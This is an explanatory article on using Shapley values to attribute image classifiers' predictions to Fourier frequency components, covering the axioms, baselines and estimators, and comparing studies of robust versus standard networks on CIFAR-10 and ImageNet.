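# Shapley-Value Attribution for Neural Network Robustness and Frequency-Domain Features

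## The Shapley value and how it is applied to a neural network

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the payoff of a joint effort among its participants. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951. Each participant receives the average of what they add to the group, taken over every order in which the group could have assembled. Machine-learning researchers later applied the rule to explain the predictions of trained models. They treat the parts of an input as the participants and the model's output as the payoff, so each part receives a share of the prediction.

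Shapley values are well suited to neural networks that classify images, because nobody can read the reasons for a prediction from millions of parameters. These networks can also change their answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers disagree about the cause. One proposal is that the networks depend on fine, rapidly varying patterns that people hardly see. Shapley values can measure this dependence if one splits the image into low- and high-frequency waves instead of pixels and computes how much each kind of wave contributes to the prediction.

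### Players, coalitions and the formula

A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $n$ players. A coalition $S$ is any subset of these players, treated as the ones who are present, and the value function $v$ assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) use the example of a company where the players are employees and $v(S)$ is the profit on a day when only the employees in $S$ turn up. When employee $i$ joins $S$, profit changes by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, which is called the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$.

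The difficulty is that the amount depends on who is already there. A salesperson may add a lot on a day when the workshop is full and nothing on a day when it stands empty. Shapley's rule averages over the possibilities:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players who came earlier, $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those still to come, and $n!$ orders altogether. So the same quantity is also a plain average over orders $\pi$, where $P_i^{\pi}$ stands for the players ahead of $i$:

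$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl(v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr)$$

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Here, "at random" means that player $i$ is equally likely to arrive in any position, so every coalition size carries the same total weight. The related Banzhaf value instead gives every coalition the same weight, so mid-sized coalitions dominate it because most subsets are of middling size.

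### A game with three frequency bands

Suppose a network classifies a picture of a horse, and the players are three frequency bands of the picture: low frequencies L (the large shapes), middle frequencies M, and high frequencies H (edges and fine texture). The value of a coalition is the network's score for "horse" when only those bands are present, minus its score when no bands are present, so the empty coalition has value 0. The other values, invented for this example, are $v(L)=0.5$, $v(M)=0.2$, $v(H)=0$, $v(LM)=0.7$, $v(LH)=0.6$, $v(MH)=0.2$ and $v(LMH)=0.9$.

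Three players can arrive in six orders. The table gives what each band adds at the moment it arrives.

| Order of arrival | L adds | M adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, M, H | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L, H, M | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| M, L, H | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| M, H, L | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| H, L, M | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| H, M, L | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.233 | 0.083 |

The averages sum to 0.9, the score of the full image. The subset formula gives the same values. For L, the weights are 1/3 when it is added to the empty set, 1/6 each when it is added to M alone or H alone, and 1/3 when it is added to both, so $\phi_L = 0.5/3 + 0.5/6 + 0.6/6 + 0.7/3 \approx 0.583$.

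The high band scores 0 by itself, but its Shapley value is 0.083 because it adds to the prediction once the large shapes are present. Simpler tests would misstate the bands' contributions. Showing the network each band alone gives scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which sum to 0.7 and leave 0.2 of the prediction unassigned. Deleting each band from the full picture lowers the score by 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1.2 and so count some of the prediction twice.

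### The four axioms

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only way of dividing a payoff among players that satisfies four axioms. Pollard and Wray (2025) state these in their usual modern form in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole payoff (strictly, to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$). Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who contribute equally to every coalition. Linearity requires each player's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of that player's shares in the two games. The null player axiom gives zero to a player who never changes the value of any coalition. Shapley's original list had three axioms because he worded efficiency in a way that already covers null players (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*).

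The four requirements leave only one answer because any game is a sum of simple pieces, each of which adds a fixed amount if and only if every member of a certain group is present. In the three-band game, L alone adds 0.5 and M alone adds 0.2. L and H together add 0.1 beyond their separate values ($0.6-0.5-0$), the full trio adds another 0.1, and every other group adds nothing. Within each piece, players outside the group are null and get zero, players inside it are interchangeable and get equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total. By linearity, a player's Shapley value is the sum of its shares across the pieces. H therefore receives half of the pair's 0.1 and a third of the trio's 0.1, which is again 0.083. The amounts that players contribute together beyond what they contribute separately are called interactions. The Shapley value splits each interaction evenly among its members, but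 it doesn't show which interactions a player's credit came from.

Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms still determine the same division even when they are imposed only on games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of $v$. This suits the explanation of a single prediction, where there is only one game to divide.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the argument to machine learning and named the resulting family of methods SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They replaced the classical axioms with three properties. Local accuracy is the efficiency axiom under another name. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input receives no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other features, the feature's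 credit must not fall. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three. It is disputed whether a division of credit that satisfies the axioms is also a useful explanation.

### From a game to a network

A neural network cannot run with half its input, because its first layer expects a number in every position. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) explains that one must therefore choose a convention for depriving the model of information. The Shapley axioms do not help with this choice, because they hold for any game used in the formula, and many different games fit the same network.

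Such a game requires choosing the players, the payoff, and the baseline, which replaces absent players. Players can be single pixels or large groups. Pollard and Wray, who study models that answer questions about videos, treat each video frame and each word as a player. The payoff is usually the network's score or probability for one class on one image, but it can also be the loss or a figure for a whole dataset. The choice of baseline has caused most of the problems.

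The simplest baseline is a fixed reference input $b$. To explain an image $x$, we set $v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})$, which means running the network $f$ once on a hybrid that takes the present features from $x$ and the absent ones, $\bar S$, from $b$. Zeros are a common choice for $b$, and Pollard and Wray use them to blank out absent frames. This method takes little compute and involves no estimation, but the result depends heavily on $b$. Chen and colleagues give a small example with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If the data encode "male" as 0, a zero baseline gives gender a share of 0 in a man's prediction. If the data encode "male" as 1, and the model is adjusted so that its outputs stay the same, the share is −10. In images, a pixel that matches the baseline always gets a share of 0, so a black baseline makes black objects look unimportant.

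A second approach fills the gaps with values from other inputs and averages the results:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x'$ runs over a sample of images, often from the training set. This is the marginal value function, which *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan et al., 2026) calls the standard one. It gives the same values as repeating the fixed-baseline calculation with each sample image as the baseline and averaging the results, so the outcome no longer depends on a single arbitrary baseline. But the hybrid images can be unrealistic because the borrowed features may not fit with the ones that were kept, as when half the pixels of a horse are combined with half the pixels of a ship. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that such implausible inputs can produce misleading attributions.

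The conditional value function repairs that. It draws the absent features only from values that are plausible given the present ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP using the conditional version, then introduced the marginal version as an approximation that holds if features are independent. The conditional version is hard to compute. Chen and colleagues point out that if one conditions on a height of 5.879 feet, hardly anyone in the dataset will match, and with many features the only match may be the input itself. In practice, one has to train another model, either to generate plausible values for the missing features or to predict the network's average output from partial inputs, and that model's errors carry over into the explanation.

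The conditional version also measures something different. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Its marginal value would have been zero. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises the fixed-baseline and marginal versions for this, arguing that they overemphasise the algebra of the model at the expense of the statistics of the data. For studying attacks, though, the algebra seems more relevant, because an attacker edits the network's inputs directly and need not preserve the correlations of natural images. Coarse and fine structure are correlated in photographs (the outline of a horse is both a large shape and a sharp edge), so a conditional value could credit the high-frequency band with information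 that the network takes from the low-frequency band.

### The cost of exact values and three ways around it

Applying the formula exactly requires $v(S)$ for every coalition, and $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions. Three bands need 8 evaluations and ten bands need 1,024. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so treating each pixel as a player requires $2^{1024}$ evaluations, a number with 309 digits. A marginal value function multiplies the work by the number of sample images used for each average. Boetius and colleagues note that exact computation is #P-hard, which theorists regard as even harder than the better-known NP-hard. A fast general method is therefore unlikely, though shortcuts may exist for particular networks. Researchers either keep the number of players small or estimate the values.

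Permutation sampling follows from the second formula. It draws a random order, adds the players one by one to the empty coalition, and records how much the output changes at each step. It then averages these changes over many orders. One pass takes $n+1$ evaluations and gives a marginal contribution for every player. The changes in each pass sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so the estimates always satisfy efficiency. The estimates are correct in expectation, and their error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of orders. Antithetic sampling improves them with little extra computation by following each order with its reverse. In the three-band game, the order L, M, H alone gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Averaging it with its reverse gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which is already close to the true values.

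Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for an additive game, one in which each player has a fixed price and a coalition is worth the sum of its members' prices, that comes as close as possible to the real one. The closeness is a weighted sum of squared errors, and the weight of a coalition is

$$W(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With these weights, the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the coefficients to add up to the whole payoff. With ten players, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014, so the fit depends most on coalitions that contain almost none or almost all of the players. An older method called LIME fits the same kind of additive model but chooses its weights by rule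 of thumb, so it generally does not recover Shapley values. In practice, Kernel SHAP draws a limited number of coalitions according to $W$ and solves the regression on those. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for small images of handwritten digits.

Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on tree-based models, for which exact Shapley values are available. With 10 and with 79 features, Kernel SHAP with antithetic samples converged fastest. With 280 features, methods that take more samples for the features whose contributions vary most did better, probably because many features hardly mattered and needed few samples. None of these models was a neural network, and even a tiny image has far more than 280 pixels.

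Deep SHAP works only on neural networks, but it is faster than methods that work on any model. It treats a network as a chain of simple operations whose Shapley values are easy to compute one at a time. For each operation, it computes a multiplier by dividing the operation's share of credit by the difference between its input and the reference. It then multiplies these multipliers backwards through the layers, as in the chain rule. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose Deep SHAP in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* because one backward pass replaces the thousands of model evaluations that Kernel SHAP needs.

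Deep SHAP only approximates Shapley values, as a single hidden unit can show. Suppose the unit outputs $\max(0,\,-1+a+b)$, with a reference of $a=b=0$ and an actual input of $a=1$, $b=3$. The sum inside rises from −1 to 3 and the output rises from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is 3/4, and Deep SHAP credits $a$ with 0.75 and $b$ with 2.25. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 and 2.5, which average each input's contribution over both orders. $a$ adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, while $b$ adds 2 if first and 3 if second. Both pairs of values sum to 3, so checking the total would not reveal the error. In a deep network, such errors can accumulate across layers, and more computation does not reduce them as it does sampling error.

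The choices of baseline and estimator are separate, and two studies that report "Shapley values" for the same network may have computed different things. Chen and colleagues sort 24 published algorithms by these two choices. They recommend that any study based on Shapley values report both, along with the reference data and, for sampling methods, some evidence that the estimates have converged.

### Adversarial examples and how researchers measure robustness

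An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set bound, so that the network misclassifies it. On CIFAR-10 a common bound is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People rarely notice the difference. Corruptions such as noise and blur are a separate test of robustness, since nobody designs them against a particular network.

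Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to find adversarial examples. It computes how the network's loss (its error on the correct label) would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the image back inside the bound if it has strayed:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\bigl(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x \text{loss}(x_t,y)\bigr)$$

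Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $y$ is the correct label, and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ projects the result back to within $\epsilon$ of the original image. An attack typically repeats this step tens of times.

Standard training fits the network to ordinary images. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on the images during training and fits the network to the altered versions, still with the correct labels. The network then has to get the answer right even on the worst nearby image the attack can find. This makes training take several times more computation. Researchers can train the same architecture both ways and compare the resulting networks.

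Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack and perturbation bound, and it means little unless both are stated. Robust accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on the true figure, because PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. Some defences cause it to miss them by making the gradients useless to the attacker, without making the network more robust. AutoAttack guards against this by running a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and counting an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them.

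### An image as a sum of waves

The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For one colour channel of an $m$ by $m$ image with pixel values $I(x,y)$, the coefficient of the wave that completes $k$ cycles across the image and $l$ cycles down it is

$$F(k,l)=\sum_{x=0}^{m-1}\sum_{y=0}^{m-1} I(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i(kx+ly)/m}$$

Each coefficient is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the phase, which determines where the crests fall. The coefficient $F(0,0)$ is the sum of all pixel values and so sets the average brightness. There are as many coefficients as pixels, and an inverse transform recovers the image exactly. *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) uses units in which frequencies run from 0, which is uniform colour, to 1/2 in each direction,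 which is one oscillation every two pixels.

Because pixel values are real numbers, $F(-k,-l)$ is the complex conjugate of $F(k,l)$, with the same magnitude and a phase of opposite sign. Together, the two coefficients describe a single wave in the image. A 32 by 32 channel has 1,024 coefficients, of which 4 are their own partners and the other 1,020 form 510 pairs, so there are 514 waves to switch on or off. Removing one coefficient of a pair and keeping the other makes the pixel values complex, and software that discards the imaginary part then halves the wave's amplitude. A Shapley calculation is therefore cleaner when both partners join or leave as one player.

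Most studies go further and group waves into bands by their distance from zero frequency, which cuts the number of players from hundreds to a handful. But bands of equal width hold very different numbers of waves and very different amounts of signal. In a 32 by 32 channel, only 49 of the 1,024 coefficients lie within a distance of 1/8 from zero, a quarter of the way to the limit of 1/2, yet in photographs those 49 carry most of the contrast. The credit that goes to "the high frequencies" therefore depends on where a study sets the boundary between bands.

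The baseline problem also arises with frequency bands. If absent coefficients are set to zero, removing the high band leaves a blurred image, and the training data may well have included similar ones. Removing the low band leaves a grey field with faint outlines, which probably resembles nothing in the training data. A low score for the high band alone may therefore reflect how unfamiliar the image is as much as any lack of information in it.

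### The high-frequency hypothesis

The hypothesis linking robustness to frequency-domain features is roughly as follows. Fine patterns in images carry some information about the correct label, and a network under standard training picks up any pattern that helps it predict, whether or not a person could use it. People rely mostly on large shapes and barely notice fine patterns. Because fine patterns are also faint in most photographs, changing each pixel by a few steps can overwhelm them while leaving the large shapes intact. The network's answer then changes, though the image looks the same to a person. De Mijolla and colleagues used Shapley values to investigate whether sensitivity to adversarial examples goes together with dependence on high-frequency fluctuations.

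A "high" frequency in a Fourier transform means fast relative to the pixel grid, but the detail an eye can resolve depends on how large the picture appears. When a 32-pixel image is enlarged to fill a screen, one oscillation every two pixels is a coarse checkerboard that anyone can see if the contrast is strong enough. The patterns in question escape notice mainly because they are faint.

In the three-band game, the hypothesis implies that H should receive a larger share in a network with standard training than in one with adversarial training. This can be tested, but a component's share of the prediction does not measure how vulnerable the network is to attacks on that component. In a linear model with a fixed baseline, a component's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the baseline, whereas an attacker who shifts the component changes the output by the weight times the shift.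 For example, if a fine component has a weight of 10 and lies 0.01 from the baseline, and a coarse one has a weight of 1 and lies 0.5 from it, their Shapley values are 0.1 and 0.5. But shifting each by 0.05 changes the output by 0.5 for the fine component and only 0.05 for the coarse one. A network can therefore give its high frequencies little credit on ordinary images and still be vulnerable to attacks through them.

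## Fourier components as features: the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In an October 2020 preprint, De Mijolla and colleagues proposed explaining networks in terms of features that mean something to people, which single pixels rarely do. They converted an image into a different set of features, computed Shapley values for those features, and converted back to pixels whenever they needed to run the network. One such conversion is the Fourier transform, which let them compare how much a robust and a non-robust network rely on each frequency.

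### Swapping waves between two images

Take an image $x$ of a horse with label $y$, and a coalition $S$ of frequencies. To find the value of $S$, one draws a second image $x'$ at random and transforms both images. One then keeps the horse's coefficients for the frequencies in $S$, fills in the rest from $x'$, transforms the mixture back into pixels and runs the classifier. Averaging over many second images gives

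$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[f_y\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(\mathcal{F}(x)_S,\ \mathcal{F}(x')_{\bar S}\bigr)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $f_y$ is the network's probability for class $y$. This is the marginal value function again, with waves in place of pixels. Because the transform is linear, each hybrid is the sum of two filtered pictures. If $S$ holds the low frequencies and $x'$ is a truck, the network receives a blurred horse with the outlines of a truck laid over it.

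Borrowing absent waves from $x'$ gives every hybrid a natural amount of contrast in each band, which avoids the blurred pictures and grey fields that result from setting those waves to zero. The hybrids are still odd images, because an edge in a photograph consists of waves of many frequencies whose crests line up, and waves from two photographs don't line up. Replacing a wave also both removes evidence for "horse" and adds evidence for whatever $x'$ shows. Swapping low frequencies alters the picture far more than swapping high ones.

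The method needs an invertible transform. *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (2025) criticises recent methods of this general kind as impractical because they require a fully invertible map between the model's inputs and the features people understand. This requirement is an obstacle for features such as "has a beard", but not for Fourier coefficients.

De Mijolla and colleagues used two rules to group the Fourier coefficients into players. The first groups the three colour channels, so that a wave joins or leaves in red, green and blue together. Otherwise a hybrid could combine the horse's red wave with the truck's green and blue ones, and the Shapley values would mix the effects of colour and frequency. The second groups each coefficient with its complex conjugate, so that both halves of a wave come from the same image. On a CIFAR-10 image, these rules reduce 3,072 coefficients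 to 514 players.

### From one image to a whole dataset

A Shapley value for one image explains one prediction. To describe a network as a whole, de Mijolla and colleagues average the values over labelled images, always with the correct class as the payoff. By the efficiency axiom, these global values $\Phi_i$ add up to

$$\sum_i \Phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl[f_y(x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f_y(x')\bigr]$$

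The first term is the average probability that the network gives to the correct class. It equals the expected accuracy if each answer is drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities, which differs slightly from the usual accuracy, where the answer is always the most probable class. The second term is what remains when the image has no connection to the label, and it depends on the balance of classes. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes and the probabilities sum to 1, so this baseline is exactly 0.1. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.93 on average, its global values sum to 0.83, and each frequency's value is its share of this total.

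This gives the numbers a clear meaning, but comparing them across networks takes care. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, so the robust network's values usually add up to a smaller total, and comparing shares of each network's total is more informative than comparing raw values. Positive and negative contributions also cancel in the average, so a wave that helps with half the images and does equal harm to the other half gets a global value of 0, the same as a wave the network ignores.

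### The experiments

De Mijolla and colleagues compared a robust and a non-robust ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. The robust network came from a public library of adversarially trained models run by MadryLab, a research group at MIT. On CIFAR-10, they used projected gradient descent (PGD) with a bound of 8/255. They estimated the Shapley values from 10,000 Monte Carlo samples.

With 10,000 samples, the values of single waves could be quite noisy, but an average over many waves of similar frequency would be much steadier, and the hypothesis only concerns such averages. There are 514 players and their values total at most 0.9, so the average share is below 0.002. If each sample gives one marginal contribution for a wave, and these contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the wave's value is 0.0005, more than a quarter of the average share.

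In one example from the experiments, the network misread a horse as a ship. Shapley values can explain such an error if the payoff is the probability of "ship", because the waves with large positive values are then the ones that pushed the network towards the wrong answer. For an attacked image, however, each coefficient is the sum of the original photograph's coefficient and the perturbation's. Its Shapley value covers both, so it doesn't show how much of the push came from the attacker and how much from the original photograph.

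The global values are more directly relevant to the hypothesis and indicate that the robust network relies on low frequencies, as predicted. De Mijolla and colleagues present the frequency results as plots without numbers, so readers can see the direction of the difference but can't quote its size or margin of error. The comparison also involves very few networks. Adversarial training changes much more about a network than its use of frequencies, and the comparison can't show which change makes it robust.

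For larger images, de Mijolla and colleagues used Restricted ImageNet, a version of the ImageNet photo collection that merges related classes into a few broad ones, such as dog and bird. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, an image has about 25,000 separate waves even after the grouping. To make the calculation practical, they sorted all of these waves into 25 features, with an average of about 1,000 waves each.

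Grouping waves into bands before calculating Shapley values doesn't give the same result as calculating a value for each wave and then adding them up by band. Suppose a network recognises a class only when three particular waves are all present, two of them in one band and the third in another. If each wave is a player, each gets a third of the credit and the first band's waves total two thirds, whereas if each band is a player, each band gets half. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet values are therefore not directly comparable, even where they support the same conclusion.

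The preprint also includes an experiment on textures. The network is listed as a ResNet-50 in the main text and as a ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, in the appendix. This is probably a slip, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to find out which network produced the values.

### Occluded frequencies

Five months earlier, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, had examined the same hypothesis without Shapley values. Their measure, occluded frequency, removes one frequency from the full image and records how far the network's score for a class falls:

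$$O_i=f^c(x)-f^c\bigl(x\text{ without frequency }i\bigr)$$

The score $f^c$ is the logit, the raw output before the network converts it into a probability. The experiments used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform with only real coefficients, and removed all components of the same frequency together.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to a ResNet-50 with standard training on CIFAR-10 and to adversarially trained versions. The lowest frequency mattered most in every network. Middle and high frequencies scored close to zero in the robust networks but made up more of the total score in the standard network. Wang and colleagues also showed an image with its highest-scoring frequencies removed, and the change was very hard to see.

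This measure needs only one run of the network per frequency, plus one for the intact image. But it measures only what a wave adds when all the others are present, so it misses redundancy. If either of two waves is enough for the network to recognise a horse, removing one of them changes nothing and both score 0, whereas their Shapley values would each be half the payoff. Fine texture in a photograph usually spreads over many neighbouring frequencies, so a network could depend heavily on the high band as a whole even if no single frequency in it scores much. Another complication is that the measure uses logits, so a network with smaller logits gets smaller scores at every frequency.

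The two studies agree about low frequencies, but they aren't independent. Wang and colleagues took their robust networks from the same MadryLab library, and both studies used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Their agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice between occlusion and Shapley values, but it is much weaker evidence about whether other robust networks behave the same way.

Wang and colleagues also argued that attackers should prefer high frequencies, but this argument is weak. They proved that the total pixel change is at least as large as the change in the zero-frequency coefficient, $\|x-x'\|_1\ge|X_0-X'_0|$, and inferred that low-frequency changes require larger pixel changes. But the same inequality holds for every other coefficient, since each is a sum of pixel values multiplied by numbers of magnitude 1, so it gives no reason to prefer high frequencies to low ones.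 They also ran several attacks on 200 images and found the largest changes at middle and high frequencies. However, they divided each change by the size of the original coefficient, and high-frequency coefficients in photographs are small, so a perturbation of equal strength at all frequencies would look much the same on that scale.

Researchers still test frequency bands by removing them one at a time. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) filtered single bands out of recordings and measured how well detectors still found faked sounds. Without the band from 7.2 to 8 kHz, the equal error rate (the error at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common) rose from 8.3% to 27.2% for a detector built on the speech model Whisper. For one built on Qwen2-Audio, removing the band from 5.6 to 7.2 kHz lowered the error from 13.4% to 9.8%, so that band had been misleading the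 detector. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) applies a more elaborate formula to recordings of brain activity, adding up gradients of the network's output along a path from the signal without a band to the full signal. The total equals the difference between the outputs for those two signals, which is the same occlusion score that removing the band gives.

### Which study came first

Chen, Ren and Yan (2022), in *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, wrote that theirs was, to their knowledge, the first work to apply the Shapley value to the frequency domain of deep neural networks. The preprint by de Mijolla and colleagues came earlier, and even its current revision, from December 2021, predates the 2022 conference where the later paper appeared. Chen, Ren and Yan cite Wang and colleagues and another paper on Shapley values that Frye and de Mijolla co-wrote, but not this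 preprint. They also set absent components to zero instead of taking them from another image, as the preprint does.

### Frequency-band values for other signals

This approach suits vibration, sound and brain recordings because specialists already describe them by frequency. However, some studies report Shapley values per band without treating the bands as players. *Subject-Specific Analysis of Self-Initiated Attention Shifts from EEG* (2026) computed SHAP values for individual features of brain recordings and then combined them by band. The fast gamma band received 0.367 of the normalised total, alpha 0.103 and theta 0.080. As with the ImageNet bins, a band's Shapley value could differ from this combined figure if the band were treated as a single player.

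*CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats frequencies as the players when explaining a network that diagnoses machine faults from vibrations. A damaged bearing knocks each time the damaged spot makes contact, and each knock makes the machine ring. The pitch of the ringing is the carrier frequency, and the rate of the knocks is the modulation frequency. The method splits the signal into cells, each combining one carrier frequency with one modulation frequency. It replaces absent cells with values from other recordings, converts the result back into a vibration signal and runs the network on it, much as de Mijolla and colleagues did with images.

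They first tested it on artificial signals, where they knew which components distinguished the classes. All three classes shared a component that rang at 1.5 kHz with 50 knocks per second, so it carried no information about the class. Fault 1 signals also had a component at 2.5 kHz with 100 knocks per second, fault 2 signals had one at 3.5 kHz with 125 knocks per second, and healthy signals had one with random frequencies. The network classified 99.98% of test signals correctly. The shared component received no credit, and each fault's component counted in favour of its own class and against the others. For a healthy signal, most of the credit went to the absence of the two fault components. A value function that fills gaps from other recordings can detect the importance of this absence, because some of those recordings contain the faults.

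The comparison between CS-SHAP and an older method, Freq-SHAP, is the most useful part for people working with images. Freq-SHAP uses only the carrier frequency. In real bearing data, two types of fault rang at about 3.5 kHz and 3.3 kHz, and Freq-SHAP gave that region both positive and negative values for the same class. CS-SHAP's values separated the two faults by their knocking rates. Frequency bands in images could pose the same problem, since a horse's mane and the grass behind it may share a band, and a single value for the band would combine their effects.

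The evidence for CS-SHAP is weaker on real machines than on artificial signals. Chen, Chen and colleagues judged the real-machine explanations by eye, on single recordings, and concede that this validation is subjective. In a gearbox test, they called it unreasonable that Freq-SHAP gave almost no credit to components with strong energy in the signal, but a network's output may not depend on a strong component. Their hybrid signals can also be physically impossible, because mixing modulation components from different recordings can imply negative energy at some moments, and the method has to take the square root of that energy to rebuild the signal.

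## Frequency components under standard and adversarial training: the 2022 study

Chen, Ren and Yan presented their study at NeurIPS in 2022. They computed Shapley values for the frequency components of ordinary and attacked images and compared the values across classes. They then used the values to alter a network's training images.

Chen, Ren and Yan were responding to *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and Huang, 2019), which proposed a version of the high-frequency hypothesis. One of its experiments separated low frequencies from high ones at a single radius of 12. Chen, Ren and Yan objected that this kind of division hides differences between images, and between waves on the same side of the line. It also doesn't account for why some attacks succeed even though they change only low frequencies.

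### The game

The players are the Fourier coefficients of one image $x$, except $F(0,0)$, which sets the average brightness and always stays. Absent coefficients become zero. The payoff is the network's output for the correct class $y$, measured from its output when every player is absent:

$$v(S)=f_y\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\sigma_S\odot\mathcal{F}(x))\bigr)-f_y(\bar x)$$

The mask $\sigma_S$ is 1 for each coefficient in $S$ and 0 for every other coefficient, and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The image $\bar x$ is $x$ with all waves removed, which leaves a flat rectangle in the picture's average colour. By efficiency, the Shapley values add up to the output for the full picture minus the output for this rectangle. If a picture's overall blueness raises the network's output for "ship", that effect is already included in the output for the rectangle, so no frequency receives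 credit for it.

The formula does not specify whether "output" means a probability or a logit. The sampling script in Chen, Ren and Yan's public code is named after the softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities, so "output" likely means a probability. The distinction matters for attacked images because a probability cannot fall below 0, while a logit has no lower limit.

Chen, Ren and Yan calculated Shapley values for patches of frequency coefficients, although their abstract refers to "every frequency component". On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), they divided the 32 by 32 grid of coefficients into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each with 2 by 2 coefficients, which gives 256 players. On ImageNet they used a 32 by 32 grid of patches, each with 7 by 7 coefficients, which gives 1,024 players. This is still much finer than the 25 bins that de Mijolla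 and colleagues used on large images.

If the patches form a regular grid, as the description implies, they split all 510 conjugate pairs, where each pair is the two coefficients that together describe one wave. On a 32 by 32 grid, the partner of column $2p$ is column $32-2p$, and the partner of column $2p+1$ is column $31-2p$. These two partner columns always fall in different patches, and the same holds for rows, so the four coefficients of a typical patch have their partners in four different patches. When about half the patches are present, a given wave is complete about a quarter of the time and absent about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, only one of its two coefficients is present, which can leave the wave at half strength.

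The published formula masks each coefficient separately, and neither the paper nor the code's README mentions that each wave has a pair of coefficients. Masking them separately should barely change averages over all waves of similar frequency, since both halves of a wave have the same frequency. The effect on single patches could be larger. If one half of a wave has a positive value and the other a negative value, the wave appears at half strength in both the picture made from positive components and the one made from negative components. Chen, Ren and Yan use both kinds of picture later, so this is worth checking before repeating the work.

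### Samples, error and computing time

Chen, Ren and Yan estimated the values by permutation sampling, with 2,000 samples per image on the CIFAR datasets and 1,000 on ImageNet. They justified the first figure with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average strays far from its true value. If a player's marginal contributions have variance $\sigma^2$, then an average of $m$ of them misses the true Shapley value by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $\sigma^2/(m\epsilon^2)$. To keep that probability below $\delta$, one needs

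$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}$$

The 2022 study measured an average variance of 0.001814 on the first 200 training images of each CIFAR-10 class. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.005$, the formula gives $0.001814/(0.05\times0.000025)\approx1{,}450$ samples, which the study rounded up to 2,000.

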